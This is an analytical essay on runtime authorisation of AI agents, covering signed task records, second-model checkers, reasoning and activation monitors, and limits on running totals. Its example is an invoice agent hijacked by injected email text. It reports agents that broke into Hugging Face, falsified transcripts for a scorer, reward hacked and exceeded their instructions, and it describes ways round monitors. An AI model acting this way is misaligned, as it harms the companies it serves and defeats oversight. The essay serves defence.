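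An instruction is easy to record, but its meaning can be ambiguous. Ernstberger points out that "clean up this repository" could mean removing generated files, deleting unused code or reorganising the whole project. Similarly, actions can comply with a policy's text but defeat its purpose. For example, someone could get around a limit of 10,000 euros per payment by making ten payments of 9,900 euros to the same new account.

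Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, call "verified" intent a category error because no software can read what the user wants. A system can predict that a payment will stay within budget and confirm afterwards that it did. But it can't confirm in the same way that the payment matched the user's intent, because the user's feedback depends partly on how things turned out. They want systems to report whether an action passes or fails the rules and, separately, give an estimate, labeled as uncertain, of whether it fits the user's wishes.

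That objection seems too strict for the clearest cases. An accounts manager who learns that 8,400 euros went to a thief can say with certainty that she didn't want that. The objection has more force for routine questions in an agent's work, such as whether she would have wanted a late invoice paid before a disputed one.

Bhatia and Neuman are also right about names. In early 2026 Mastercard and Google released a standard called Verifiable Intent, which cryptographically ties an agent's purchase to limits that a person approved, such as the amount, the merchant and the time window. The standard also carries the person's open-ended instructions but doesn't claim to enforce them, so despite its name it verifies a set of limits rather than intent.

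### Binding each action to a signed task

One method avoids interpretation by recording the task in a form that code can compare with each action. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), this record contains the objective in words, the resources and actions the task permits, and the resources it prohibits regardless of any other permission. Whoever starts the session fills in the record beforehand, and the agent can't change it.

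The most detailed worked example comes from cryptocurrency. In October 2026 attackers took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, whose preliminary investigation found no evidence that anyone had stolen its private keys. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026) considers an attacker who controls a service allowed to request signatures. Such an attacker can obtain a genuine signature for a payment that no customer requested. A hijacked invoice agent is in much the same position as that service.

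Their Intent-Bound Withdrawal Authorization Protocol (IWAP) has six steps:

1. The customer confirms the recipient, amount, asset and network. An "intent authority", separate from the withdrawal service, signs a record of these details and sends it straight to independent checkers.
2. The withdrawal service proposes a transaction. A checker decodes the exact bytes and compares every effect with the signed record. It holds the transaction if anything differs or is unclear.
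3. The checker obtains fresh attestation evidence, tied to this record and this transaction, that approved software is running.
4. The checker asks another service to mark the record as used and charge the amount to a spending budget, in one indivisible operation.
5. Each signer compares the resulting certificate with its own decoding of the transaction before it releases a signature.
6. The withdrawal service broadcasts the signed transaction.

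The budget in step 4 admits a new charge x only if

U + x ≤ B,

where U is the amount already committed in the period and B is the cap.

Syed and colleagues built a small version in Python and tested it on synthetic records. It accepted all 3,000 good requests and rejected all 1,200 bad ones, which included changed recipients, changed amounts, replays and expired records. When 64 requests of 20 units each competed at once for a budget of 100, it admitted exactly five in each of 20 trials. The researchers also removed seven of the checks one at a time, and each removal let through the request they had designed to exploit it.

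Perfect scores are less impressive here than they would be for a filter that reads text, because the program only has to apply exact rules to cases its authors chose. A more informative test gave the attacker the intent authority's key. False records then passed every comparison, and only the budget cap limited the theft. With caps of 100, 250 and 500 units, the attacker took 90, 225 and 450, because the rest was reserved for fees. The method therefore requires trust in the service that records what people asked for, instead of the service that acts. It also can't protect a customer who knowingly approves a criminal's address.

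A decision can become outdated between the last check and the signature, for example if an alarm goes off. *Release-Bound Withdrawal Authorization for Bitcoin Custody* (2026) addresses this by putting decisions to issue and orders to pause into one agreed sequence, so it is always clear which came first. The scheme can't recall a Bitcoin transaction after issue, because anyone with a copy can submit it.

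For the invoice agent, a record signed by the manager who approves an order would stop the fraud in the same way that a capability limited to the account on file would. The signed record works well here because a payment has few fields and the manager knows them in advance.

### When a model writes the task down

Users are unlikely to fill in IWAP's thirteen fields for every small job they give an agent, so some researchers have a language model derive the record from the user's request before the agent reads anything else.

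*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a short-lived "intent certificate" that comes only from the user's own message, never from attachments, web pages or tool results. If the user asks for a summary of this period's records, the certificate covers reading and summarising, and the system hides the export tool from the agent. If the user asks for a new entry of 23.50, the system rejects a proposed entry of 2,350. If the user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete the one the user picks, the system issues one certificate for the search and another for the deletion, the second only after the user has picked a record.

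The certificate can't give the agent anything that ordinary policy forbids, however badly the model misreads the request, but it can still be too broad. In 306 trials with real models, Zhu and Wang's system completed no unsafe action, but it accepted unsafe authority at rates of 9% to 27%, always as unexecuted drafts. They could remove these drafts only by giving up a substantial amount of useful work, and they name the precision of the certificates as the main remaining problem.

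*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) measures how often checking an agent's tool calls against a plan stops attacks and how often it flags harmless tasks. A model reads the user's objective and the list of tools once, then writes a plan stating which tools the task needs, which values their inputs may take and sometimes the order of the calls. Ordinary code then checks each call against the plan in a few microseconds. On recorded runs of an agent from 2024, the full audit cut the attack success rate from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it also flagged 40% of harmless tasks. A looser version, which let the agent look up the user's own data freely and dropped the rules about order, blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks and let 4.3% of attacks succeed.

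Shavit also sent flagged calls to a reasoning model, which saw the objective, the plan and the earlier calls but no text from tools. It cleared between 22% and 25% of the harmless calls and none of the harmful ones. A much simpler defence, in which a model picks only the tools a task needs, let 6.5% of attacks through with no loss of useful work. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from taking away tools. Reading the user's request more finely stops a few percentage points more attacks, but loses a meaningful amount of useful work. These figures come from replaying old logs. In Shavit's live test of a current agent, no attack succeeded even without the audit.

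### Asking a second model

Another method leaves the task in ordinary language and uses a separate model to check, before each action, whether the action fits the task. Google's semantic governance gateway and Claude Code's auto mode both do this, and more test results are available for auto mode.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that checks an agent's actions by reading the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the checker, and it removes tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. Actions that can do little harm skip the check. For the rest, a fast filter returns a yes or no and leans towards blocking, then a slower pass with written reasoning re-examines whatever the filter flagged. The checker is instructed to treat anything the agent chose by itself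 as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

The two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions across 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. They missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change), and the checker treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history.

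Whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual requests for approval. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts stopped only about 5%. The testers knew they were in a test environment, so they may have taken less care than they would with their own files, but the gap is too large for that to be the only explanation.

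Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to attack the system with hidden instructions, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested. This is little evidence that the checker works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence of whether a checker helps. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% under OpenAI's own automatic reviewer, which seems to have stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

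The figures are much worse when instructions are ambiguous. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test that placed things the agent was allowed to touch next to things it wasn't. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's permissions and blocked 19.8% of the legitimate ones. Some of the misses happened because auto mode lets agents edit files inside a project without a check. Among the kinds of action the checker does review, the miss rate was still 70.3%. The test sought out the hardest cases, so its figures don't contradict Anthropic's.

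If the invoice agent's job includes updating supplier records, the checker receives a permitted edit followed by a permitted payment. It doesn't receive the email, so it can't trace where the new account number came from. Anthropic accepts this limitation to keep hostile text away from the checker. Origin labels would fill the gap, because software can flag a value as untrusted without passing on the text.

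The checker's answer also loses its value outside the company. A supplier's agent receives the message "90% likely to match the user's intent" without the conversation behind the number or an explanation of how the first company weighed it. Bhatia and Neuman argue that such a bare score is worse than no score if the receiver naively trusts it. Sending the evidence as well would expose private conversations.

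### Reading the agent's reasoning and internal activity

The remaining method is to look for signs of the agent's intent. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor, usually another model, can read that text and raise an alarm.

OpenAI has a strong anecdote in favour of monitoring agents' written reasoning. In July 2026, agents running a security test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitor of written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The paper also cites a finding by METR, an organisation that investigated the incident, that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated because they believed a scorer would read them.

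The written reasoning is getting less informative too. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the institute's tests of unreleased models. A model's stated judgement also doesn't always match its conduct. In one of the year's incidents, a model carried out a kind of attack that it often called harmful when asked separately.

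Researchers have therefore turned to activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes each token. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the numbers from the description. Anthropic explains that nobody can check a description directly because nobody knows what an activation really encodes. Training instead rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, which would be difficult to achieve with a vague or irrelevant description.

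Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, these descriptions showed that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output, and other methods supported the finding. But a language model writes the descriptions and can make things up, so a description can contain false details even if it helps rebuild the numbers. Producing one for every step of every agent would also take a lot of compute.

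A probe, a small program trained to recognise one pattern in the activations, uses fewer resources. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating to score well on a task. A probe checks only for the behaviour its makers chose, so it needs no general account of what the agent is trying to do.

Lindsey implies that progress will be gradual. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has shifted from trying to explain them completely to safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. Tools that turn internal activity into text now feed Anthropic's production monitors, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says more broadly that the limits of many monitoring techniques are "poorly understood".

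Even a perfect reading of the model might not save the 8,400 euros, because a misled agent can have an innocent aim and nothing to hide. It could reason that "the supplier has moved to a new bank, so the record needs updating before payment", and its internal activity could match. Reading a model is most useful against agents that conceal something, so it is poorly suited to the fraud that accounts departments have most reason to expect.

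### How many alarms are real

Any method that estimates intent can produce mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare, even if the method is accurate. For example, a company's agents might take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A checker that catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of 999,900), so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

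In general, with N actions, h of them harmful, a detection rate s and a false-positive rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

hs / (hs + (N − h)f).

The table applies this to the same million actions, using Anthropic's published rates for auto mode. In the final row, a company checks only its 10,000 riskiest actions, which include all 100 harmful ones. The middle rows are only illustrations, because Anthropic measured its detection and false-positive rates on different sets of actions.

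| Checker | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Auto mode, fast filter alone | 93 | about 85,000 | 0.1% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 83 | about 4,000 | 2.0% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1%, risky actions only | 99 | 99 | 50% |

Improving the detection rate barely helps, because it is already near its ceiling. For half the alarms to be real across all million actions, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000, the same as the share of actions that are harmful. Leaving safe actions out of the check has the same effect without requiring a better checker. Auto mode and Shavit's audit both do this when they let an agent read ordinary data freely. The rule that selects the risky actions is an ordinary access policy.

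How disruptive a false alarm is depends on who handles it. In auto mode, the agent receives a refusal and usually finds another way, and a person gets involved only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If people had to review every alarm, 10,000 a day at one minute each would take 21 employees a full working day. They would probably get worse at reviewing them, as Anthropic's testers did.

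Stopping an agent can also do damage when the alarm is real. Bhatia and Neuman imagine an assistant that pays a deposit to reserve a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands the tenant's full bank history and biometric identification. A monitor rightly halts the exchange, but the tenant loses the deposit without a chance to negotiate. Bhatia and Neuman recommend setting the threshold for action mainly by whether the action can be undone.

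Choosing the threshold requires knowing how often the checker is right, which is hard to establish. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess its own conversations for misuse. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because the classifier is also a model, these percentages measure agreement between two models rather than accuracy.

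### Whether authorisation needs intent at all

Supporters of intent verification point out that permission to take an action doesn't show that anyone wanted it. *Access Control Is Not Enough* states that "a valid key does not guarantee a valid decision" and gives the example of an agent with an analyst's access to a database that tries to delete a table when asked to summarise trends. In *Agentic AI breaks zero trust*, Herbert, a product manager at the identity vendor Strata, describes an agent that reconciles invoices and passes every zero-trust control, yet launches further agents, collects sensitive data and leaves its access tokens unprotected.

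Neither example requires a theory of intent, because a read-only credential prevents the deletion and ordinary rules can limit new agents and the handling of tokens. Anthropic's incident log has a better example. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster and tried to cancel the job with the most similar name. Every agent in that role needs permission to cancel jobs, and only the user knew which job they meant.

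Ernstberger states the critics' view: "Runtime authorization does not need to read an agent's mind." It only has to establish that the next action is safe enough to allow, not that the agent is doing the task correctly. The system applies fixed rules first. In uncertain cases, it considers what the agent has read, where data is going, how sensitive the resource is and what happened earlier in the session, and it sends the riskiest cases to a person. For the cancelled job, the system would check who owns the job and, if the name didn't match, ask the user.

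The two camps end up with similar systems. Ernstberger's reviewers see the user's instruction along with the other evidence, so they too compare the action with the request. *Access Control Is Not Enough* calls for fixed policy checks before any judgement about meaning. Their disagreement matters mainly when a company decides what an agent may do after a favourable verdict. A company that believes its software has verified the manager's intent may let an agent make an irreversible payment on that basis, while one that treats the verdict as an estimate will ask for something more first.

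A signed token proves that someone's key delegated authority, but adding more cryptography can't prove that the person intended a particular action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies two ways to prove intent: a person approves the consequential actions, or formal methods show that the action necessarily falls within the original instruction. Formal methods can't yet do this for most instructions in ordinary language.

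Human approval works only if people pay attention. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to approve single actions but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but the contrast suggests a company should ask its staff to approve a task once, in a form they can read, and use code to keep the agent within that task.

### Whether a signed task is anything new

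Payment companies already work this way. Rules adopted under the EU's second Payment Services Directive require the code that a customer uses to approve an electronic payment to be specific to the amount and the payee, and the code becomes invalid if either changes. OAuth, the usual standard for giving one program limited access to another, has had an extension for structured descriptions of a permitted request since 2023. Syed and colleagues cite both. Their contribution is to combine transaction policies, attestation and spending limits, none of which they claim to have invented, and to set exact rules for what happens when part of the combination fails.

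*Bounded Agents* presents intent as separate from permission because intent concerns whether an action is relevant to the declared task. But it also proves that declaring an intent within the agent's existing permissions can only narrow them. Such a declaration therefore applies least privilege to a single task, which NIST's zero trust standard already calls for. In *Agent-ZTA*, Khan and Syed (2026) concede something similar about their model for chains of agents, writing that a sufficiently expressive ordinary policy engine could use the same information if somebody supplied it.

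Zhu and Wang write that existing mechanisms "can enforce a request bound once it is represented", and that agents add the need to derive that bound from a sentence somebody typed. Enforcing a signed task is therefore ordinary fine-grained authorisation, which a zero-trust team can run with tools it already understands. Turning "sort out the supplier invoices" into the right fields, however, depends on how models interpret language. Tests can measure how often this goes wrong, but a team can't find every error by reading the policy. If agent security needs specialists, this is one of the jobs they would do.

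## What limits on behaviour can enforce

An instruction like "sort out the supplier invoices" is hard to turn into exact permissions, but some limits make sense whatever the instruction. For example, no accounts agent should send 396,000 euros to one new bank account in an afternoon. These limits range from a list of permitted tools, which takes minutes to write, to statistical models of normal behaviour.

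### Six kinds of limit

The table lists the limits roughly from simplest to hardest. The last column shows what a policy decision point has to store to apply each limit.

| Limit | Example for the invoice agent | What the decision point remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed tools | May read email, edit supplier records and pay, but not create user accounts | Nothing |
| Limits on arguments | No payment above 10,000 euros | Nothing |
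| Running total | No more than 50,000 euros a day to one bank account | A sum for each account and day |
| Forbidden sequence | No payment to an account within two days of a change to it | When each account last changed |
| Approval for irreversible acts | No deletion of a supplier unless a manager has approved that deletion | Who approved what, and when |
| Statistical baseline | An alert when payments look unlike those of the past three months | A model of past behaviour |

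The first two limits need no memory and can still stop many attacks. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, had a language model choose a list of permitted tools for each task before the agent started, then assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks also used to test CaMeL, these lists ruled out 83% to 87% of attacks. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks and over 600 tools, they ruled out only 32%, because most attacks there used tools that the task needed.

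Limits on arguments help when someone knows the right values beforehand, which is often not the case. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. The agent learns the recipient and the amount only by reading the transaction history, so no one can write them into a rule before the agent starts. A rule that tracks the agent's earlier steps can require it to read the history first, then refund only a sender and amount that appear there.

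Approval rules depend on memory too, and on its quality. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write one such rule as

for every object a: destructive(a) → approved(a) at some earlier time.

The rule was applied to recorded attacks on agents. In one, the agent searched a database, read a record, called a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then deleted the record. The rule raised no alarm because the monitoring software counted the `confirm_for_deletion` call as an approval. An approval offers little protection unless it comes from a person, through a channel the agent can't write to, and names the thing to delete.

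Unlike the other five limits, a statistical baseline doesn't require anyone to specify what is forbidden. If the invoice agent normally makes 30 to 50 payments a day, 40 payments to one account would be unusual, but a baseline that tracks only the daily total would miss the fraud. Agents also lack the working rhythm that makes human baselines useful.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows that any monitor relying on a fallible score faces a fixed trade-off between blocking harmless actions and missing harmful ones. Adding more rules based on the same information can't improve that trade-off. Tests on an unguarded agent may also mislead, since an agent whose action is blocked may try something else.

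### Forty payments of 9,900 euros

Suppose a hijacked invoice agent makes 40 payments of 9,900 euros to an attacker's account in one day. Each is below the 10,000-euro limit, so a decision point that considers one request at a time approves them all, and the company loses 396,000 euros.

A running total stops most of this. Let S(k, d) be the amount already committed to bank account k on day d. The decision point allows a new payment of x euros only if

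x ≤ 10,000 and S(k, d) + x ≤ 50,000,

and then adds x to S(k, d). The first five payments bring the total to 49,500. A sixth would bring it to 59,400, so the decision point refuses it and the 34 that follow. Ray analyses a cap of the same form and shows that one counter for each recipient and day is enough to enforce it.

That counter has to track payments by bank account number, because an attacker could set up 40 supplier names that share one account. It has to persist after the agent's session ends, or a restart would reset it, and every agent that can pay has to share it. The date must come from a clock the agent can't change. The decision point also has to check the total and update it in one indivisible step, as the cryptocurrency protocol IWAP does with its spending budget. Otherwise two payments arriving together could both pass against the same old total.

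Even a well-kept counter leaves gaps. An attacker with 40 bank accounts could send 9,900 euros to each, so the company needs a second total for all recently changed accounts. The attacker could also make only five payments a day and collect the full 396,000 euros in eight days, so the company needs a weekly or monthly total as well. Each extra total will sometimes delay a large but genuine order.

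Small permitted steps can also add up to a forbidden disclosure. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on the open-weight model Qwen3-30B a calendar task with a limit on how much it could reveal in total. Each disclosure was permitted on its own, but the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose reduced this only to 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total prevented all violations and blocked no harmless runs. An agent running on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard, so the violation rate depends heavily on the model.

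### What a monitor cannot enforce

When an agent exceeds a limit on a running total or completes a forbidden sequence of actions, the record of its actions up to that point shows the violation. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that watch a system's steps and stop it when the next step would break a policy. He proved that such monitors can enforce only policies whose violations always show in a finite stretch of observed behaviour, which computer scientists call safety properties. The limit arises because a monitor has access only to what the system has done so far, not to what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

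Schneider's simplest example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs one bit of memory to record whether the program has read a file, and it blocks every message once that bit is set. A two-day hold on payments to a changed bank account works the same way, except that the monitor stores a date instead of a bit.

His result shows that a monitor can't enforce a policy requiring something to happen eventually, such as a policy that a customer who pays must receive the service. However long the customer has waited, the service might still come next, so no finite record shows a violation. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after taking the money, but it can't make the seller deliver. Likewise, a monitor can block an invoice agent's wrong payments but can't guarantee that suppliers get paid. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge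 this limit in their own system, which has no tool call to block if a hidden instruction makes the agent stop working.

With a deadline, a monitor can detect the violation but can't prevent it. If the agent must pay within 30 days, the record shows the failure on day 31, but as Schneider points out, a monitor that can stop a program still can't stop time from passing. Basin et al. (2012) later refined his result by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

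A company can sometimes make an unenforceable rule enforceable by reversing the order of events. Ray shows that no gate can enforce a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, because the gate can't take back a payment that has gone out. But a gate can easily make the agent get the confirmation before it pays.

Schneider's result also rules out enforcing policies that depend on comparing different runs. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is busy but not why. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same busy period is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Either offer is fine by itself, and only comparing the runs shows that the reason the user was busy influenced the offer, which could let an outsider infer that reason.

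Pandey and colleagues prove that, for this kind of leak, a monitor that considers one run at a time must either raise false alarms or catch nothing. They also tested nine language models as monitors. When the models judged single steps, eight blocked nothing in 30 trials and the ninth blocked something in three. Eight models flagged all 30 pairs when they saw both runs together, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged 17.

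A monitor can still prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter policy, such as blocking every message once the agent has read anything confidential. Rules that track data sources refine this idea. Schneider notes that a system that obeys a stricter policy always obeys the original one too, but the stricter policy may also forbid legitimate work. A monitor that blocks everything enforces every safety property but makes the agent useless.

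Schneider's limit is less restrictive for an accounts department than it sounds. Paying an account too soon after its details change, exceeding a daily total and deleting a record without approval are all visible in the log of actions before the harm is done. The limit matters more for an agent that handles secrets in conversation.

### Whether anyone can list an agent's actions

All of these rules refer to types of action, such as "pay" or "delete". In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue that nobody can list an agent's actions in advance, because a model selects each one and composes its parameters as it runs. Their example is a support agent that decides to email a summary to a business partner. No policy author could have foreseen that specific email, because the agent chose the recipient and wrote the text at runtime.

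The paper concludes that companies must govern agents at run time through five functions: discovering which agents exist, proving their identity, deciding on each action, keeping evidence of what happened, and tracking each agent's components. Both authors work for Aurite AI, which is piloting such a system with a few customers. They say the paper is not an evaluation.

In their system, the decision point refuses any undefined type of action. It records the names of the action and its parameters, but not the parameter values, and an operator can then decide whether to define the action. The system keeps one row per action type, because a refused agent tends to retry and could otherwise fill the table. The decision point also checks a kill switch on every request, so an operator can stop an agent at its next action instead of waiting for its credential to expire.

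A policy needs to list only types of action, not every possible action, which weakens the argument about listing actions. The rule "no payment above 10,000 euros" covers every payment, though nobody could list them all. Oswal and Cadeddu's system keeps a list of action types, which the customer can extend. Every tool call also passes through an interface that ordinary software defines, so an invoice agent with five narrow tools has five types of action, whatever the model outputs. Oswal and Cadeddu accept that simpler checks inside the agent's own software are enough when the set of actions is small and fixed, the agent stays within one organisation's systems, and no outsider will need proof of what it did.

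The argument is much stronger when one of the tools is a shell, a program that runs typed commands. The interface then offers one action, "run this command", and the command can copy a file, install software or upload the customer database. Schneider pointed out in 2000 that a rule against sending messages works only if the monitor recognises every way to send one, and some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Tiffany and colleagues say that their rules don't work reliably on a tool that runs arbitrary Python code, and they removed one such tool from their tests.

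One solution is to judge a command by its effects. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command on a disposable layer over the computer's files and holds back its network requests. It records the command's requests to the operating system and translates them into eleven kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying and uploading. It then applies or discards the changes according to a policy.

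In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but the system allows the first and blocks the second because it has recorded that the file now contains confidential data. In tests on recorded runs of coding agents, the system blocked all the attacks whose effects it could trace and wrongly stopped about one harmless run in twenty. Some of those false alarms came from searches across the whole disk, which open secret files whether or not the agent uses their contents.

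Someone can list the eleven kinds of effect in advance, so even a shell is more manageable than Oswal and Cadeddu's argument suggests. But the method can't follow data through a database or a background process, so it has to forbid these or refer them to a person. A browser seems harder still, because when an agent clicks "confirm" on a website, the effect happens on somebody else's server, where the company can't trace or discard it.

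### Limits along a chain of agents

When agents delegate work to other agents, a limit has to hold for the whole chain. In Agent-ZTA, Khan and Syed separate what an agent may do at most from what it may do now. If a user delegates to agent A, A to B, and B to C, then C's maximum authority D_C can contain only operations that every link in the chain passed on. The authority C can use at time t is E_C(t), and the model requires

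E_C(t) ⊆ D_C.

Suppose a coordinating agent delegates to a payment agent that is allowed to read supplier records and make payments. A monitor then reports that the coordinating agent has opened a hostile email. The payment agent's credentials are still valid and D has not changed, but the policy can remove payments from E while still letting the payment agent read records.

Warnings can also travel up the chain. If the payment agent reads hostile text, the decision point reassesses the coordinating agent's work on that branch, while its unrelated tasks continue. A policy can put a branch in a restricted mode or in a "jail" mode that permits only a few harmless operations. The decision point refuses a request if a required report on an agent's condition is missing or out of date.

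Khan and Syed report no measured results. They use their rules to derive the decision in each of six situations, and say only a direct comparison could show whether their model beats a well-configured alternative. The model also depends on something else to detect the trouble. In the invoice fraud, nothing detects the hidden text, so no warning reaches the decision point and the payment goes out.

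The bounds are sets of permitted operations and don't include running totals. If four payment agents each had their own daily limit of 50,000 euros for the same account, an attacker could collect almost 200,000 euros a day. To enforce a combined limit, the company would have to track the total in the payment system that all four agents share.

### Attacks blocked, tasks lost and delay added

Several tests from 2026 measure the benefits and drawbacks of enforcement. In addition to their lists of tools, Tiffany and colleagues had a model write a full policy with memory for each task, using only the user's request and the tool descriptions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that records how an agent's messages and tool results depend on one another and checks each action against formal rules. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs to check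 them against five general rules, such as a ban on financial actions without prior approval.

| Test | Effect on attacks | Effect on harmless work | Added time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sapien on AgentDojo | Policies ruled out 93–95% | 1 to 5 fewer of 97 tasks completed | 66–144 seconds a task, up from 12–62 | Tiffany and colleagues |
| Sapien on Toolathlon | Policies ruled out 65% | Success rate within 4% of an unguarded agent's | 679 seconds a task, up from 548 | Tiffany and colleagues |
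| FORGE on AgentDojo | Success rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9% | Tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5% | About 6% | *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* |
| FORGE on airline customer service | No attacks in this test | Tasks completed rose from 74.7% to 81.5% | Under 7% | *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* |
| Five general rules on recorded AgentDojo runs | Flagged 70% of successful attacks | Flagged 29% of harmless runs | Not measured | Kekatos and colleagues |

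Sapien faced a harsher test than FORGE. FORGE's designers counted the attacks that worked, while Sapien's designers assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether the policy left any route to the attacker's goal. More than four fifths of the attacks that Sapien's policies did not block depended on the meaning of content, such as a false statement in an email the agent was allowed to send.

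Most of Sapien's delay comes from writing the rules. Its ordinary checks take less than a millisecond, as does the median check in FORGE's customer-service tests. *VIGIL* (2026), which checks rules over an agent's whole run, reports an average delay of 4.38 seconds per run, 92.5% of which comes from a single call to a language model. A company whose rules, such as a daily payment cap, stay the same from task to task should avoid most of this delay.

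Oswal and Cadeddu describe other drawbacks but give no figures. Each decision needs a trip across the network, and each agent needs a helper program running beside it to manage its credentials. If the control system fails, every agent it governs has to stop.

The effect on useful work varies widely. FORGE stopped agents from completing about a fifth of the tasks on AgentDojo but helped agents in airline customer service. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that a guard can help by blocking a wrong database change that would silently have ruined the rest of the task. But *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) measured guards on the same customer-service benchmark as FORGE and found no significant effect. A company therefore can't count on such gains without testing its own rules.

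On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the general rules flagged 97% of successful attacks but also 79% of harmless runs. The false-alarm rate was high because the recordings contained no approvals, so the rule "no payment without approval" flagged every payment. Kekatos and colleagues then tried a rule that compared a payee with data from earlier in the run. Such a rule depends on that data being reliable, and an attacker who planted one line of text could evade it in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Accepting only payees from the lookup that was supposed to supply them prevented this evasion without reducing detection or adding false alarms.

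### Least privilege with memory, or a new requirement

Limits on behaviour can be regarded as least privilege that takes an agent's past actions into account. For example, a limit on a running total leaves the agent with less permission each time it uses some. Schneider justified such policies by citing Saltzer and Schroeder, arguing that a richer notion of "minimum access" lets least privilege separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones more accurately. Basin et al. likewise include history-based access control among the policies that Schneider's monitors can enforce. The history-aware algorithms that NIST prefers in its zero trust standard could keep the total for the 40 payments. Even the proof about comparing runs uses existing theory, as Pandey and colleagues say.

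Bounds can also be read as a new requirement, because zero trust as companies deploy it checks access but not conduct. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that a network policy that lets an agent reach the payment system doesn't determine which payments the agent may make. The simpler algorithms that NIST also accepts would approve all 40 payments. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds a gap between checking single actions and keeping a whole task safe that no current system closes reliably at scale.

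The first reading is right about the theory, and it counts against the claim that limits on behaviour need a separate discipline. The second is more useful to a company buying a product, because a product that "supports zero trust" may have a decision point that stores nothing from earlier requests. A buyer would learn more by asking whether the decision point keeps totals across sessions and agents, and whether an agent can alter the records used to calculate them.

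## What proof of action establishes

Records that an agent can't alter also matter after its payments have gone out. Suppose the invoice agent hands its approved payments to a second agent run by an outside payment company. A week later, the supplier complains that it hasn't received its money. The buyer's staff suspect the payment company used the wrong account, but the company replies that it used the one the buyer's agent sent. Both companies can produce logs, but each wrote its own, so neither has much reason to trust the other's.

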